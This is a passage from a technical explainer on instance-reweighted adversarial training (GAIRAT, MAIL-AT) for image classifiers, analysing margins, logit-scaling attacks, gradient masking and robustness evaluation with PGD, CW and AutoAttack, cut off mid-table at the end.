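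A cleaner comparison would apply the margin to both attacks and count the images in both top fifths. Two random sets of 10,000 images out of 50,000 share about 2,000, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 20%. Running PGD twice with different random starts shows how much overlap to expect when the attack stays the same. Logging the share of total weight given to images that CW breaks is also useful. If CW breaks 50% of the training images but they hold only 30% of the weight, the weighting has reduced the influence of images on which the network needs more training.

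Holtz and colleagues describe a related problem with margins, which is that an attack may end in a different wrong class from the one used to compute the margin. They compared the logits of clean CIFAR-10 images with the network's predictions after a PGD attack and found this mismatch in a substantial number of attacks. It was worse for more robust networks. A weight based on the natural margin can therefore miss the direction in which an image is most vulnerable.

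### Misclassified and mislabelled images

Images on the wrong side of the decision boundary get the largest weights, however far from it they are, because the weight decreases with the signed margin rather than with the distance. Under MAIL-AT's settings, a perturbed image with a margin of −0.9 has about 150 times the raw weight of one exactly on the boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues intended this, because they regard the images on which the attack already succeeds as the most critical, ahead of those close to the boundary.

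A large weight may be reasonable for a hard but correctly labelled image, since the weight falls once the network has learned the image. But a mislabelled image keeps its large weight until the network has learned the wrong label. The cross-entropy gradient is also close to its maximum on such an image, and the large weight multiplies it.

Suppose that 1% of the images are mislabelled and that the network classifies all of those images by their true content. Suppose also that the weights resemble the histogram of Gao and colleagues, with a fifth of the images weighted near one and the rest near zero. The mislabelled images then hold about 5% of the total weight. This figure is inferred from the formula, not measured, and it would be smaller on a carefully labelled set.

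Earlier work gives some reason to worry about weights that favour poor training examples. Sanyal and colleagues, cited by Holtz and colleagues, found that networks become more fragile under attack when they fit such examples. Statisticians who expect bad labels usually reduce the influence of outliers. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that tradition but places GAIRAT in the opposite one, with boosting methods such as AdaBoost, which focus each new classifier on the examples that earlier ones misclassified. A simple check is to list the images whose κ has stayed at zero since the end of the burn-in period and inspect a few dozen. If many have wrong labels, a better weight function won't help much.

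### What weighted cross-entropy converges to

To see how unequal weights affect the network's answers, consider a single input that occurs with several labels. Label k has probability pₖ and its loss has a fixed weight wₖ. The network can output any probabilities qₖ that sum to one, and training minimises

L(q) = −Σₖ pₖ wₖ log qₖ

At the minimum, the derivative pₖwₖ/qₖ must be the same for every k, since otherwise moving a little probability from one class to another would reduce the loss. It follows that

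qₖ = pₖ wₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ

If the weight depends only on the input, all the wₖ are equal and cancel, and the network learns the true probabilities, as it would without weights. A weight that depends on the label changes the probabilities the network learns. With p = (0.8, 0.2) and weights (0.1, 1), the products are 0.08 and 0.2, so q = (0.29, 0.71), and the network predicts the label that is wrong four times out of five. The predicted label changes when the ratio of the weights exceeds the ratio of the probabilities, which is four to one here.

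*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding rule for a loss that counts errors instead of measuring cross-entropy. If each mistake on an input with label k carries a penalty aₖ, the best classifier picks the class with the largest aₖpₖ. Unequal penalties may be intended, for instance if missing a pedestrian is worse than braking for a shadow, but instance weights introduce them without anyone having decided that some mistakes are worse.

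The weights in GAIRAT and MAIL depend on the label. If the network classifies an ambiguous picture as a cat, the label "cat" gives the picture a positive margin and a small weight, while the label "dog" gives it a negative margin and a large weight. Kanai and colleagues describe a method by Kim and colleagues, entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT), whose weights depend almost entirely on the input. EWAT gives more weight to images on which the network's probabilities are spread out, regardless of the label. The label still has an indirect effect, because the attack uses it to choose the perturbation.

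### Weights that follow the network

The flip in the last example needed fixed weights. In GAIRAT and MAIL, the weights change with the network, and this leads to a different result. Take two classes, let q be the network's probability for the first, and give each label the weight sigmoid(−γ × margin), which is MAIL's formula with β = 0. The margin is 2q − 1 for the first label and 1 − 2q for the second. The ratio of the two weights simplifies to exp(−γ(2q − 1)), so the minimiser satisfies

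logit(q) = logit(p) − γ(2q − 1)

where p is the true probability of the first label and logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). With γ = 0, this gives q = p. With a positive γ, the extra term pulls q towards one half, and more strongly the more confident the network becomes. For p = 0.8 and γ = 10, q is about 0.56. Solving the equation numerically for other values gives:

| True probability p | q, no weighting | q, γ = 2 | q, γ = 10 |
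|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The decision stays the same in every row, but most of the confidence disappears. The effect is stronger with MAIL-AT's actual bias of β = −0.5, where q is about 0.53 for p = 0.8.

The decision also stays the same with more than two classes, as long as the weight never increases with the margin. Suppose the network settled on probabilities q that ranked a less likely label above a more likely one. The more likely label would then have the smaller margin and at least as large a weight, so its product pₖwₖ would be larger. But q is proportional to that product, so q would have to rank the more likely label higher, which contradicts the assumption. Decisions can therefore flip only when one of the illustration's assumptions fails, for example when the weights lag well behind the network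 or when the network can't treat each input separately.

The illustration makes several assumptions:

- The network can choose q freely for each input, without affecting its answers elsewhere.
- The same input occurs with different labels.
- The trainer recomputes the weights continually but treats them as constants in each step.
- Nobody perturbs the input, so there is only one point at which to measure the margin.

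The second assumption is the hardest to defend for CIFAR-10, where each training picture has one label. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* cites work by Yang and colleagues showing that the classes in benchmark image sets are separated, which suggests that the labels needn't be ambiguous even under attack. One can read p more loosely as the mixture of labels among images that a limited network can't tell apart. If p is exactly one, the equation no longer keeps q below one, and q would approach one with enough training.

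Even then, the weights make the approach very slow. At q = 0.8, the margin is 0.6, and with γ = 10 the weight is about 0.0025. The pull on the true logit is the weight times 1 − q, or 0.0005, compared with 0.2 in standard training. Dividing by the batch total partly offsets this, but the image still has very little influence compared with any harder image in the batch. A 100-epoch training run may well end before the confidence recovers.

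### Measured margins and entropy

Kanai and colleagues tested this prediction most directly. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and with four methods that favour supposedly important images: GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which adapts the size of the perturbation to each image. For every perturbed training image, they computed the logit margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any wrong class.

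Under standard adversarial training, the histogram of these margins had two peaks, one near zero for difficult images and another at large margins for easy ones. The four other methods each produced a single, sharper peak near zero. Kanai and colleagues concluded that these methods had reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the difficult ones. They found similar tendencies on other datasets.

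This is roughly what the fixed-point equation predicts. With two classes, q = 0.8 corresponds to a logit margin of 1.39, and q = 0.56 to a margin of about 0.23. GAIRAT also lowers clean accuracy by only a little over one percentage point, which is consistent with a network that keeps most of its decisions but becomes less confident in them. But the histograms can't establish which mechanism is responsible, since ambiguous labels and tiny weights would both leave the margins small. MART and MMA produced the same pattern without multiplying the whole adversarial loss by a weight that shrinks as the margin grows, so at least one other mechanism must be able to cause it.

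Entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes, is a second source of evidence. According to Kanai and colleagues, Kim and colleagues had already observed high entropy in GAIRAT and MART networks and blamed it for the networks' weakness under stronger attacks. In the two-class illustration, entropy rises from 0.50 at q = 0.8 to 0.69, almost the maximum, at q = 0.56. Kanai and colleagues consider the margin the better indicator, because an attack succeeds exactly when it turns the margin negative.

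Small margins alone don't prove that a network is easier to fool. Halving all the logits would halve every margin and leave every answer unchanged, including the answers to perturbed images. What matters is the size of the margin compared with how fast an attacker can reduce it. Kanai and colleagues express this with a bound Lₖ on how much logit k can change per unit of perturbation. An image is certainly safe if

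true logit − highest wrong logit ≥ (L_max + L_y) ε

where L_y belongs to the true class and L_max is the largest bound of any class. With ε = 8/255, a margin of 1 guarantees safety only if the two bounds add up to less than about 32. If all the logits are halved, both sides of the inequality are halved too, so the test isn't affected by scale.

These bounds are hard to compute for a deep network, so Kanai and colleagues replaced them with the size of the gradient at each image. The gradient may be larger nearby, so the test gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. Most of the methods that favour important images left a larger share of images potentially open to attack than standard training did, so scale alone does not explain their small margins. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) reports accuracy results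 consistent with this. On a WRN-34-10, MAIL was more accurate than standard training under PGD-20 but less accurate under CW and AutoAttack.

To check whether the weights have made easy images less secure, someone training a weighted model can plot the logit margins of perturbed images for the weighted network and for a baseline with equal weights. If the baseline has a peak at large margins and the weighted network doesn't, the weights have made those images less secure. Mean entropy is quicker to log but can't be used to tell easy images from hard ones.

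### When the weights stop mattering

In ordinary training, instance weights can have little effect on the final network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this across several architectures, tasks and datasets. The weights had a considerable effect early in training, but this faded. For most of the weight ratios they tried, between 256:1 and 1:256, they could not distinguish the result from unweighted training after enough epochs.

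A simplified model that Kanai and colleagues use for a different purpose helps to explain why. They assume that training can move the logits of one example directly, starting from zero, with a fixed weight w and K classes. Under cross-entropy, the logit margin M after training time t then satisfies

(K − 1)M + e^M = Kwt + 1

For large t, the exponential dominates and M is close to log(Kwt). The weight and the training time appear only as a product, so an example with a tenth of the weight simply takes ten times as long to reach the same margin. With ten classes, the margins are:

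| Training time t | Margin, weight 1 | Margin, weight 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.15 | 0.94 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.20 | 6.85 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 13.82 | 11.51 | 1.2 |

The difference between the two margins settles at log 10 ≈ 2.3 while both keep growing, so their ratio approaches one. If the network can classify every training example correctly, it doesn't have to get some wrong to get others right, and the weights mainly affect the order in which it learns them. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this formally, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends towards when many solutions fit the data.

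Adversarial training rarely fits every training example, as the remaining training errors in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* show. When a network can't fit them all, reducing the loss on one image may increase it on another, and the weights affect which image's loss increases. This effect may not fade with longer training.

GAIRAT's weights are also far more extreme than those Byrd and Lipton tested. The weight at κ = 0 is about 22,000 times the weight at κ = 10 when λ = 0, and about 160,000 times when λ = −1. In the simplified model, with a fixed ratio of 22,000, training would have to run 22,000 times as long for the guarded example to catch up. GAIRAT's ratio isn't fixed, because an image loses weight again as it starts to catch up. Many practitioners also stop training early to avoid robust overfitting, when even ordinary weights would still have an effect.

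Regularisation also changes how much the instance weights matter. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The L2 penalty keeps the margins from growing without limit, so their ratio never approaches one. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using batch statistics, also restores part of the effect, and that the extent depends on settings unrelated to the weights. The GAIRAT experiments on ResNet-18 used weight decay of 0.0005, which also penalises large parameters, and residual networks normally include batch normalisation.

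The same weight formula may therefore have a different effect under a different penalty. A fair comparison with a network trained with equal weights should use the same penalty, schedule and rule for choosing the checkpoint for both networks, and report the error on perturbed training images. If that error is close to zero, the weights may have less effect than their histogram suggests.

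## Testing the model by rescaling its logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number leaves every answer unchanged, because the largest logit stays the largest, but it can change how well an attack works. In their technical report on GAIRAT, Hitaj and colleagues rescaled the logits during the attack, and GAIRAT went from seven points ahead of standard adversarial training to about three points behind.

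### The logit scaling attack

The attack is ordinary PGD, except that at every step the attacker multiplies the logits by a number α before applying the softmax, and then follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The attacker then gives the final perturbed image to the original network, so α affects only which perturbation the search finds. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary PGD.

Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT with its public code on a WRN-32-10, using only the CIFAR-10 training images. They limited perturbations to 0.031 and tried values of α from 0.01 to 100 with two attacks. PGD-20 used one random start and steps of a quarter of the limit. Under PGD+, an image counted as lost if the network misclassified it at any of the attack's 200 steps. The robust accuracies, in per cent, were:

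| | PGD-20, α = 1 | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD+, α = 1 | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly AT | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Friendly adversarial training uses milder perturbations, picking the one with the lowest loss among those that fool the network by a set margin. The α = 1 columns repeat figures from earlier papers, and only the α = 10 columns are new measurements. The report also plots accuracy over the whole range of α, where standard and friendly adversarial training had their lowest accuracy at α = 1 and GAIRAT had its lowest at α = 10.

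The sensible comparison uses each network's lowest score. Under PGD-20, the lowest score is 46.73% for standard training and 43.89% for GAIRAT. Under PGD+, the lowest scores are 46.08% and 43.27%. GAIRAT still resists many attacks, but by this measure it resists fewer than standard training, the method it was meant to improve on.

No single value of α suits every network. Testing only at α = 10 would have made friendly adversarial training look by far the best of the three, at almost 70%. More PGD steps don't solve the problem either. Hitaj and colleagues noted that even 200, with a very small step size, hardly reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

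### Why the multiplier matters

Let z_k be the logit of class k, y the true class and q_k the probability of class k after the attacker has multiplied the logits by α. The loss is −αz_y + log Σⱼ exp(αzⱼ), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇loss = α Σ_{k≠y} q_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true class. Dividing each q_k by 1 − q_y, the total probability of the wrong classes, gives shares s_k that sum to one:

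∇loss = α(1 − q_y) Σ_{k≠y} s_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y), where s_k = exp(αz_k) / Σ_{j≠y} exp(αzⱼ)

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the positive factor α(1 − q_y) has no effect on the step. In exact arithmetic, α can therefore change a step only through the shares, which set how much each wrong class contributes and don't depend on the true logit.

Suppose the strongest wrong class, the rival, has a logit of 0.8 and the eight other wrong classes each have 0.3. At α = 1, the rival's share of the probability assigned to wrong classes is e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 8), or 17%. At α = 10, it is e^5/(e^5 + 8), or 95%.

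Rescaling the logits can reverse the direction in which PGD moves a pixel. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the rival's logit relative to the true class's at a rate of 1, but lowers those of the other eight classes relative to the true class's at a rate of 0.5. At α = 1, the weighted sum is 0.17 − 0.83 × 0.5 = −0.24, so PGD darkens the pixel and makes the rival less likely to win. At α = 10, the sum is 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.5 = +0.92, so PGD brightens it. A fixed step size makes the error worse, because the pixel moves a full step in the wrong direction however small the sum is.

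At very small α, each of the nine wrong classes has an 11% share. At very large α, only the highest wrong logit counts, and the direction becomes that of the CW attack. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) derives both limits, and *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) also finds that the direction becomes a flip between two labels when α is large. Raising α therefore gradually changes the attack from one that pushes towards all wrong classes equally to the CW attack. This fits the low accuracy under CW that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had reported for GAIRAT.

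A larger α doesn't always give a stronger attack, even in exact arithmetic. The highest wrong logit at the start of the search may belong to a class that the attack cannot reach within the allowed perturbation, while another class is within reach. A smaller α then works better because it spreads the step over several classes.

### Was the gradient missing?

Hitaj and colleagues explained their result differently, arguing that GAIRAT blocks the gradient between the loss and the image and that α = 10 restores it. To support this, they cited a figure from Croce and Hein in which fewer entries of the gradient are zero as a factor α increases.

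The figure shows the opposite of what this argument requires, because Croce and Hein divided the logits by their α. They ran 100 PGD steps on 1,000 test images against the network by Atzmon and colleagues, whose logits were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 (α = 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 in the GAIRAT report's notation) made the attack far more effective. Multiplying them by 10 would have made the gradients vanish even more completely.

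The common factor 1 − q_y shows when this happens. Take two networks that give the same answer to every input, one with a true logit of 1.0 and the wrong logits from the earlier example, and the other with all logits ten times as large:

| α | Rival's share, small logits | 1 − q_y, small logits | Rival's share, large logits | 1 − q_y, large logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.89 | 17% | 0.83 |
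| 1 | 17% | 0.83 | 95% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.12 | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 10⁻⁸⁷ |

In exact arithmetic, the last two entries in the final column would be harmless, because a number's sign doesn't depend on its size. But computers usually store these values in single precision, which rounds any probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to 1. The true class's term in the gradient then becomes exactly zero, and the step no longer pushes the true logit down. When the gap between the logits is even larger, the wrong classes' probabilities also become zero, and PGD has no direction to step in.

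Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies rounding and this second effect, called underflow, as major sources of error in cross-entropy attacks. Yu's proposed loss, which has a scaling factor chosen to minimise the error, outperformed the usual attack losses on three image datasets. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes a similar vanishing gradient in attacks that aim for a chosen class, and also recommends dividing the logits.

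The network with small logits does not have this problem at α = 1, because its common factor is 0.83 and most of the gradient passes through the softmax. Multiplying its logits by ten still helps, because it raises the rival's share from 17% to 95%.

Measurements by Kanai and colleagues suggest that GAIRAT resembles the network with small logits. In their WRN-34-10 models, the true logit exceeded the highest wrong one on perturbed training images by an average of 0.72 with GAIRAT and 6.96 with standard training. On a ResNet-18, the averages were 0.26 and 3.66. Multiplying the WRN-34-10 averages by ten gives about 7 and 70, and rounding starts to remove the true class's term at a gap of about 17. This would explain why α = 10 strengthens the attack on GAIRAT but weakens the attack on standard training. The comparison is approximate because the shares also depend on gaps between wrong logits,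 which these averages don't measure. Their GAIRAT run also used λ = 3, a milder weighting than the original λ = 0.

Kanai and colleagues also measured the size of the gradients. Networks trained with GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of the methods compared, and they gave this as the reason these networks resist PGD despite their small margins. Size alone cannot explain the resistance, because PGD discards the size of the gradient. But individual logits in these networks had larger gradients than under standard training. If individual logits change a lot with the pixels and the loss hardly changes, the contributions of different classes must largely cancel out, as in the pixel example. Some of this cancellation may occur because all the logits rise and fall together, which no choice of α would change.

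*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) supports the explanation based on shares. It says images near the decision boundary have smooth confidence distributions, meaning the network spreads its probability over several classes. It argues that ordinary attacks fail to find an effective direction for these images. An attack that multiplied the logits by five greatly reduced the measured robustness of the most vulnerable classes. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a steeper confidence distribution, was not sensitive to this rescaling.

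GAIRAT's robustness to plain PGD can still be called gradient masking, since its gradients mislead the attack. Counting zeros in the gradient would reveal masking in the network of Atzmon and colleagues but would probably miss it in GAIRAT.

### From instance weights to small logits

Hitaj and colleagues measured the accuracy of one GAIRAT network under an attack that rescales the logits. They inferred that the instance weights caused the network's weakness, reasoning that GAIRAT rescales the loss and that cross-entropy is sensitive to the scale of the logits. But rescaling the loss is a different operation from rescaling the logits.

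The perturbed cat from earlier has logits of 1.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0.0 for ship. An instance weight of 10 raises its loss from 1.10 to 11.0 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, and dog and ship still contribute to the gradient in the same proportions, 82% and 18%. Multiplying the logits by ten instead raises the loss to 5.01. It also raises dog's share to almost 100%, which no instance weight can do on a fixed network.

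However, the weights can affect the logits through training, as the flattened confidence of GAIRAT and MAIL networks suggests. A direct test would be to train a second network with the same code, schedule and random seeds but without the weighting. If the unweighted network's accuracy were lowest near α = 1 and the weighted network's were lowest near α = 10, the weights would be the likely cause.

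Even then, we could infer little about robustness from the position of the minimum. Dividing a standard network's logits by ten after training would move its minimum from α = 1 to α = 10 without changing any of its predictions. Its measured accuracy under plain PGD would rise, although the same adversarial images would still fool it. Calling this network vulnerable to logit scaling would be misleading, because the problem is that plain PGD overestimates its robustness.

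Ranking methods by their accuracy under this attack can also be misleading. Kanai and colleagues repeated it with α at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and the accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as α increased. On a ResNet-18, their own method had the lowest accuracy under logit scaling but the highest under AutoAttack. Its accuracy did not necessarily fall as α increased, so they attributed its low rank to the other methods' high robustness to PGD rather than to a weakness of its own. Its accuracy was still higher under logit scaling than under AutoAttack, so rescaling does not find the worst case.

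The GAIRAT report was also not peer-reviewed, and it gives results for only one retrained GAIRAT network. Accuracy had varied little between the original GAIRAT runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of ten points. The three-point deficit against standard training is less certain, because the baseline score comes from another paper.

The GAIRAT paper had also reported 59% accuracy under AutoAttack for a model trained with extra images labelled by another network. Hitaj and colleagues present their result as contradicting this figure, but they tested a model trained without those images and did not run AutoAttack. They expected their model to be vulnerable to AutoAttack, and other researchers later found that GAIRAT was.

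### Confidence that misleads the attack

A network's confidence can make it look robust if its logits are either small or large, and large logits can have the greater effect. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied the logits of a single TRADES network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and its accuracy under PGD varied considerably.

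Training can produce such logits without anyone intending it. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks on ordinary, unperturbed images and divided the logits by a temperature τ during training. At test time, they removed the division. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they reported these accuracies in per cent:

| Training temperature | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
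|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

The paper interpreted the high PGD scores as a surprising gain in robustness. At a temperature of 100, PGD lowered the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Such a small drop would be extraordinary even with adversarial training, and is hard to believe without it. Training at this temperature divides the logits by 100, so the network needs logits about 100 times as large to reach the same confidence. When the division is removed after training, the softmax gives the true class a probability of almost exactly one, and the gradient that PGD follows vanishes. The sudden jump in scores between temperatures of 10 and 30 also suggests a numerical threshold.

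Xuan and colleagues ran the attacks at the standard temperature of 1 to avoid weakening the gradient. The obvious check would be to repeat PGD with α = 1/τ. The CW scores are probably too high as well, since the ordinary network kept 19% accuracy under CW but PGD broke it completely.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of check on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They studied miscalibration, a mismatch between a network's confidence and how often it is right. They rescaled the logits of a film-review classifier to make it extremely overconfident. Its answers stayed the same, but its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

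Some training methods had the same effect by accident. DDi-AT, which had appeared promising for images, reached 56.54% accuracy under TextFooler and so seemed to triple the robustness of the ordinary classifier. In ablations, its overconfidence came from a step that normalises the gradient during training. Raina and colleagues then chose a temperature that calibrated the model's confidence on a labelled validation set, ran the attack on the rescaled model and tested the resulting texts on the original. The accuracy of DDi-AT fell to 18.36%, almost the same as that of the ordinary classifier.

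Calibration did not work as well for an underconfident classifier. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters individual characters, the ordinary model's accuracy was 20.11% and the underconfident version's was 32.18%, which calibration reduced only to 31.52%. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack succeeded most often, and accuracy fell to 21.98%. The search takes longer because the attack must run at each temperature tried, but it is the safer choice for underconfident networks.

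The underconfident text model isn't a close analogue of GAIRAT. Its task has only two classes, so the single wrong class has a 100% share at every α. Its confidence averaged 50.00007%, which left the attack almost no change in probability to detect. Low confidence can therefore make a model appear robust in more than one way, and the way that fits GAIRAT requires at least three classes.

A high training temperature may still bring some real benefit. Raina and colleagues trained a text model at a temperature of 200 and calibrated it before the attack. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for the same model trained at the usual temperature. This eight-point gain is more believable than a 94-point gain measured without calibration.

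### Running the test

The test needs only the trained network and an existing implementation of PGD:

1. Choose a grid such as α = 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Fix the number of steps, the step size and the random starts for the whole grid.
2. For each α, attack every test image using the rescaled logits. Then classify the perturbed images with the original network and record which ones it gets wrong.
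3. Plot robust accuracy against α. If the lowest point lies at either end of the grid, extend the grid.
4. Count an image as robust only if it survives at every α, and report the share of such images alongside the curve.
5. Repeat the test on a baseline trained with equal weights.

The fourth step can reduce the score considerably, because attacks with different values of α may succeed on different images. If the attack with α = 1 succeeds on the first four of ten images and the attack with α = 10 succeeds on the third through seventh, the separate accuracies are 60% and 50%. Both attacks fail on only three images, so the worst-case accuracy is 30%.

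Eight attempts will usually break more images than one, even if α makes no difference. A useful control is to run plain PGD with eight random starts and count the images that survive all of them. If 50% survive this control and 43% survive the grid, the seven-point difference comes from α rather than from the extra attempts. Choosing the most damaging α on the test images is legitimate because every adversarial image found this way does fool the network.

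The position of the lowest point helps to diagnose why plain PGD failed:

| Lowest accuracy | Likely reason | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Near α = 1 | The scale of the logits suits plain PGD | Try a different attack loss |
| Well above α = 1 | Steps are spread over too many wrong classes | Compare with the CW attack |
| Well below α = 1 | Large logits make the gradient vanish | Count zeros in the gradient |

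A flat curve is harder to interpret, because either the scale may not matter for this network or the attack may be failing at every α for some other reason. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), which evaluates an unusual type of classifier, varies the temperature inside its attack together with the number of steps, and also compares the attack with black-box attacks to check for gradient masking.

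Rounding can also obscure the right-hand side of the curve, where the shares favour the strongest rival but the gradient may already have vanished. Replacing cross-entropy with the following loss avoids this:

(1/α) log Σ_{k≠y} exp(αz_k) − z_y

The gradient of this loss is Σ_{k≠y} s_k ∇z_k − ∇z_y, which is the cross-entropy gradient without the factor α(1 − q_y). In exact arithmetic, PGD takes the same steps with either loss, but this loss's gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident. At large α, the model's accuracy under this loss should level off near the CW score. If accuracy rises again there under cross-entropy but not under this loss, the rise comes from numerical error.

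Some attacks do not require choosing α. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, returns the same result however the logits are scaled. The ratio of logit differences in AutoAttack is also unaffected, because α multiplies both its numerator and denominator. Xu and colleagues replace the logits with the cosines of the angles between the network's final features and each class's weight vector. Their attack is unaffected by the scale, but it also ignores differences in the lengths of the weight vectors, and this can change which wrong class looks closest.

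## Testing with attacks the training did not use

Rescaling the logits changes one setting of one attack. An attacker can also change the length of the search, the loss it maximises, whether it uses gradients, and which network it runs on. All these attacks search for adversarial images within 8/255 of the original. If the model's accuracy is much higher under one attack than under another, the first attack has missed adversarial images that the second found.

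A sensible order is PGD with many steps, then a margin loss such as CW, then AutoAttack, then an attack that only queries the network, and finally adversarial images made on another network. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, ran most of this sequence on standard adversarial training (AT), GAIRAT and MAIL-AT, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. These are their accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over four runs:

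| | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.12 | 51.58 | 51.75 | 47.92 |
| GAIRAT | 83.33 | 54.91 | 40.95 | 32.89 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.32 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |

Both weighted methods beat AT under PGD-100 and lose to it under the other two attacks. GAIRAT goes from three points ahead to 15 points behind.

### Longer searches on the same loss

PGD with many steps is the first attack to try because it needs no new code. If accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps grows, the earlier attack stopped too soon. If accuracy levels off, the search has converged, though perhaps not on the images that raise the loss most.

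GAIRAT's accuracy levels off as the number of attack steps increases. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports a test with 10 to 100 steps, each 2.5% of the perturbation limit. It takes 40 steps of that size to get from the clean image to the limit, so the shortest runs were bound to be weak. The paper concludes that the attack had converged by the longer runs, which agrees with the 200-step result of Hitaj and colleagues. These results alone would be good reason to think that GAIRAT worked.

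A better search on the same loss finds somewhat more adversarial examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues also attacked ResNet-18 models with AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 54.81% under PGD-100 to 50.95%, and AT's fell from 48.91% to 47.70%. GAIRAT was still more than three points ahead, so poor step sizes account for only a small part of its weakness.

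### Changing the loss

The CW attack keeps PGD's search and changes only the loss. If accuracy then falls sharply, the search was missing successful attacks because it used cross-entropy. In the comparison by Fakorede and colleagues, AT's accuracy was practically the same under both attacks. GAIRAT's accuracy was 14 points lower under CW and MAIL-AT's was six points lower, even though the CW attack took only 20 steps and PGD took 100.

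CW isn't always the stronger attack. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, trained networks to recognise land cover from images that record many narrow bands of wavelength. On their Houston dataset, a network with standard adversarial training had 83.85% accuracy under CW and 34.20% under PGD-50. The lower score is the better estimate of the network's robustness, so testing with CW alone would have overestimated it by about 50 percentage points.

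Margin losses have a known weakness, which Ma, Jiang and colleagues call imbalanced gradients in a 2023 paper of that name. The gradient of the CW loss is the gradient of the wrong logit minus the gradient of the true logit. When one of these is much larger than the other, it determines the sign of the difference for almost every pixel. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 1.0 and the wrong one at a rate of 0.2. The difference is −0.8, so the attack darkens the pixel, which lowers both logits. This is the right move for a single step, but many such steps can take the search to a place where both logits are low and no adversarial image is within reach. The paper's remedy, margin decomposition, first optimises one of the two logits by itself and then the difference.

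Imbalanced gradients could have hidden a further weakness in the weighted models, so Fakorede and colleagues also ran an ensemble of margin decomposition attacks. On the ResNet-18, accuracy was 47.90% for AT, 32.70% for GAIRAT and 44.14% for MAIL-AT, all within 0.2 points of the AutoAttack figures. Imbalanced gradients may still explain why a plain CW attack misses some images, but AutoAttack already finds nearly all the failures that the specialised attacks find.

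### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

Any network's accuracy should be somewhat lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, because AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks. For the ResNet-18, the gap between PGD-100 and AutoAttack was 3.7 points with AT, but 22.0 with GAIRAT and 11.0 with MAIL-AT.

Dividing the gap by the PGD score makes it easier to compare networks with different accuracies. For GAIRAT, 22.0 divided by 54.91 is 40%, so at least 40% of the images that withstood PGD-100 have an adversarial version that AutoAttack can find. (The true share is slightly higher if AutoAttack misses any image that PGD breaks.) For AT, it is 7%. The same calculation for the other experiments of Fakorede and colleagues gives the percentages in brackets, after the accuracies under PGD and AutoAttack:

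| | AT | GAIRAT | MAIL-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
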